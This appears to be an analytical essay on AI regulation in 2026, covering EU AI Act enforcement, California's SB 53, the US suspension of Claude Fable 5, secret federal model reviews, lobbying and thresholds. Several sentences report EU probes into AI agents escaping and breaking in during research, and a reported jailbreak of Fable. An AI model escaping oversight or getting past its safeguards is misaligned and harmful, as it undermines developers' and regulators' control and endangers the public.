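The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and the original draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations. The power to fine developers of these models took effect more than five years after the proposal. Rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

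The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as legally binding. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced and which had occurred in Europe.

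Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has apparently not yet fined a frontier developer or recalled a model, so the clearest change is that developers must answer its questions and risk a fine for misleading answers.

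The EU's Act exempts some research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers the agents' break-ins, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources think the attacks could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If so, the largest possible fine for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Otherwise, the EU's Act has much the same gap as the AI Kill Switch Act.

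American states passed laws faster by requiring less. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law could therefore expose, but not prevent, a retreat like Anthropic's in February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

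New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, doesn't take effect until January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is also too recent to have a track record.

An agency can keep up with AI better than a legislature can if the law lets it revise the details and officials use that power. The European Commission, for example, can update the AI Act's compute threshold but had not committed to doing so by April.

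### The suspension of Fable

A government can act much faster if it doesn't wait for a new law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was the same model as Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards that made it suitable for the general public. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company switched off both models for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, and an official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order.

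The restrictions ended and Fable returned on 1 July (Park, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 Is Back After US Lifts Export Controls*). The suspension lasted 18 or 19 days, depending on whether the first evening is counted.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The method was to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed only a few minor, previously known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* relays reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had helped bring the problem to the government's attention. When officials asked for a fix,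 Anthropic reportedly disputed how serious the problem was.

The government clearly caused the suspension, but the public evidence does not show whether it was right to do so. Anthropic was losing customers, so its account is not neutral. Its strongest argument is that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models for this reason would mean recalling all of them. Officials could reply that the same weakness is more dangerous in a more capable model. If so, they should have been able to show what Fable could do that other models could not.

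CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. Transformer reports that these tests had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

The order was also a poor fit for the problem. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, but American criminals could misuse a jailbreak just as easily. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still left the model available to those criminals.

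### Federal review behind closed doors

The administration has since made its reviews more regular, but not more public. In June, Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the government was already doing this informally during the summer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of approved organisations for two weeks, and nobody published the criteria for choosing them.

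Officials finished the framework in August and decided to keep it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes it as voluntary. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, says it covers closed frontier models, exempts open-source ones, and limits how the developer's own staff can use a model during the 30 days. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) points out that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

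Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and so does Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation. Developers can still legally release a model without a review, but they all saw what happened to Fable, and De Mooy thinks they probably comply because resisting would hurt them more. A licensing law would let a developer read the standard and appeal against a refusal, neither of which it can do now.

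De Mooy considers security reviews before release reasonable in principle. She would let officials keep their test methods secret but have them publish which abilities trigger a review and how long it can take. Export rules for encryption worked like this for decades. The government kept its assessment methods classified but published the key lengths that required a licence, so companies knew their obligations.

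### Who gains from which rules

Keeping the AI review framework secret helps the companies that have seen it, because they can plan releases around it while newcomers have to guess. Officials briefed only a handful of firms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, and others may stay out of the reviews because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

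This looks like regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. If that were the whole story in AI, the leading developers would all want strict rules and their challengers would all oppose them. In fact, the most active companies have wanted quite different things:

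| Company | What it has lobbied for | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for powerful models in 2023; the defeat of California's SB 1047 in 2024; national rules that override state ones | Barriers to newcomers from licences; lower costs from one national rulebook |
| Anthropic | SB 53; compulsory testing and a federal power to block models; some override of state laws in its October draft | Rivals that bear the same safety costs; protection from sudden orders like the one against Fable |
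| Meta | The defeat of SB 1047; looser rules in the states and in Europe, where it refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models | Freedom to publish open models; lower costs |
| a16z | Rules on the use of AI instead of its development; the defeat of SB 1047 | Lower costs for the start-ups it owns shares in |

Each of the four positions fits the interests of the company that holds it, including the positions in favour of fewer rules. a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of a political fund that raised more than $100 million to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. It would therefore be inconsistent to dismiss Amodei's arguments because Anthropic might profit from them but accept a16z's at face value.

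The positions also have drawbacks for the companies that hold them. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would slow Anthropic's own research, and a16z has invested in OpenAI, which might benefit from barriers to newcomers. Self-interest therefore explains the general direction of the lobbying better than every detail of it.

Companies can also capture rules by weakening them. The White House accord, for example, lets its signatories choose their own auditors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for a "moat" that keeps competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). An official who worries only about moats may overlook rules that are too weak for all companies.

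### Whether thresholds protect small firms

Supporters of regulation reply that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act spare small firms the heaviest duties, so a start-up with ten employees would not need a compliance department.

Critics answer that a threshold can discourage a company from growing past it. Suppose compliance costs $12 million a year once revenue exceeds $500 million, and a company keeps 30% of its revenue as profit. Just below the threshold, it earns $150 million. At $520 million, it earns

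0.30 × $520 million − $12 million = $144 million

The company would be worse off until its revenue reached $540 million. That might matter to a company that was hardly growing, but one growing by 50% a year would get from $500 million to $540 million in about ten weeks. The threshold alone is unlikely to stop a successful AI developer.

A more serious worry is that thresholds help the leading companies stay ahead. Officials learn how the largest companies work and base their tests on what they learn. Banks and hospitals may then insist on a model that has passed those tests. A small developer exempt from review could lose the sale because it has no certificate, even if its model is just as safe. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by publishing the tests and letting exempt developers take them voluntarily.

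### What a privacy law did to mobile apps

The best-known figures on the harm done by digital regulation come from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, they recorded which of 4.1 million apps were available in Google's Play Store, how many people had installed each one and how many had rated it.

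About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

Losing an app that nobody uses does little harm, so Janßen and colleagues also checked whether the missing apps would have been popular. If developers could predict success, the law would have stopped only the apps with poor prospects, and the number of hits would hardly have changed. If success were pure chance, halving the number of new apps would halve the number of hits. The result was closer to pure chance, as the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell almost as much as the total.

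Using a model of how people choose apps, the researchers estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit to users by 32%. This figure leaves out any privacy benefits that users did not notice. Apps became less intrusive after the law, although that trend had begun before it.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself, because it was clearing out old and low-quality apps at about the same time. In one day, more than a month before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the months after the law, roughly as many as before. The law should have affected both stores, so the claim that it drove out a third of all apps is weak.

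The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues found a drop of about half on Apple's store as well. But the law applies to any app that handles the data of people in the EU, so there was no good comparison group of unaffected apps. New apps had also become rarer before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues think developers were preparing for the law, but a worldwide shortage of ideas for new apps would have produced much the same decline.

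The 47% figure doesn't transfer well to frontier AI. Before the law, developers launched about 200,000 apps a quarter on Google's store, and most earned little, so even $5,000 in legal fees could make an app not worth launching. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice $10 million in compliance costs, or 0.1% of its revenue. It would care much more about a delay, which the app study did not measure.

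The study is more relevant to rules that apply to thousands of small businesses, such as the EU's duties for high-risk systems or a treaty that required safeguards starting at 10^21 operations. The finding about hits may also apply to AI, since investors are not obviously better at predicting which AI laboratory will succeed than which app will. If a licensing law discouraged half of all new laboratories, it might prevent nearly half of the good ideas that new laboratories would have had. This is a reason to keep thresholds high and leave small experiments unregulated.

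### Power over AI as a danger

Verdon fears a cartel of the state and a few companies more than he fears AI itself, and some events in 2026 support him. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The White House refused, although its legal authority to do so was unclear, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

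The Commerce Department's record is another reason for caution, because SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would all put the new regulator there. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times report that the department's agents investigated Megaspeed for suspected chip smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it restricted exports to Megaspeed in November. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions, though nobody has established that they did. The department would probably still have to help enforce any compute cap, since it already controls exports of the chips.

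Congress had passed no licensing law, but the government still controlled access to models through export controls and informal pressure, which gave Anthropic little protection. Supporters of regulation can therefore argue that a law would limit official power as well as create it. Anthropic drew this conclusion the day it lost Fable. It objected to the order but repeated its support for a power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

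If the July version of FRONTIER had been law, a provisional order could have kept Fable off the market for longer than the actual suspension did, but the commerce secretary would have had to explain the danger, and Anthropic could have challenged the order.

A new law would not automatically remove existing powers. If a licensing authority approved a model, the president might still use export controls against it, unless Congress also restricted those, as Anthropic's October draft proposed. Courts and time limits are also slow compared with a release schedule, so a company that expects to win in court after three months may still give in immediately.

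Leaving the decision to developers concentrates power too. Before the White House intervened, Anthropic alone chose which companies could use Mythos to defend themselves. No rival sold anything comparable, so the companies left out could not turn to another supplier.

### What voters want

People who never buy AI models can still vote on how the government should treat the companies that make them. In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm counts more than 40 successful ballot measures against data centres, somewhat more than Landes does. After the elections, Democrats held 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats.

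Several winners had campaigned for stricter rules. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, called for a pause on AI development. California elected Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

These results are good evidence that many Americans want more control over AI, but poor evidence about which kind. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it can't distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about losing control of AI. People also had many other reasons to vote for Democrats. Few of them had to consider the drawbacks of more control, such as a medicine arriving two years later.

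Purchases don't show whether customers want a company to build its next model. Someone can pay $20 a month for ChatGPT because they find today's model useful and, without contradicting themselves, vote for a candidate who wants to slow OpenAI down.
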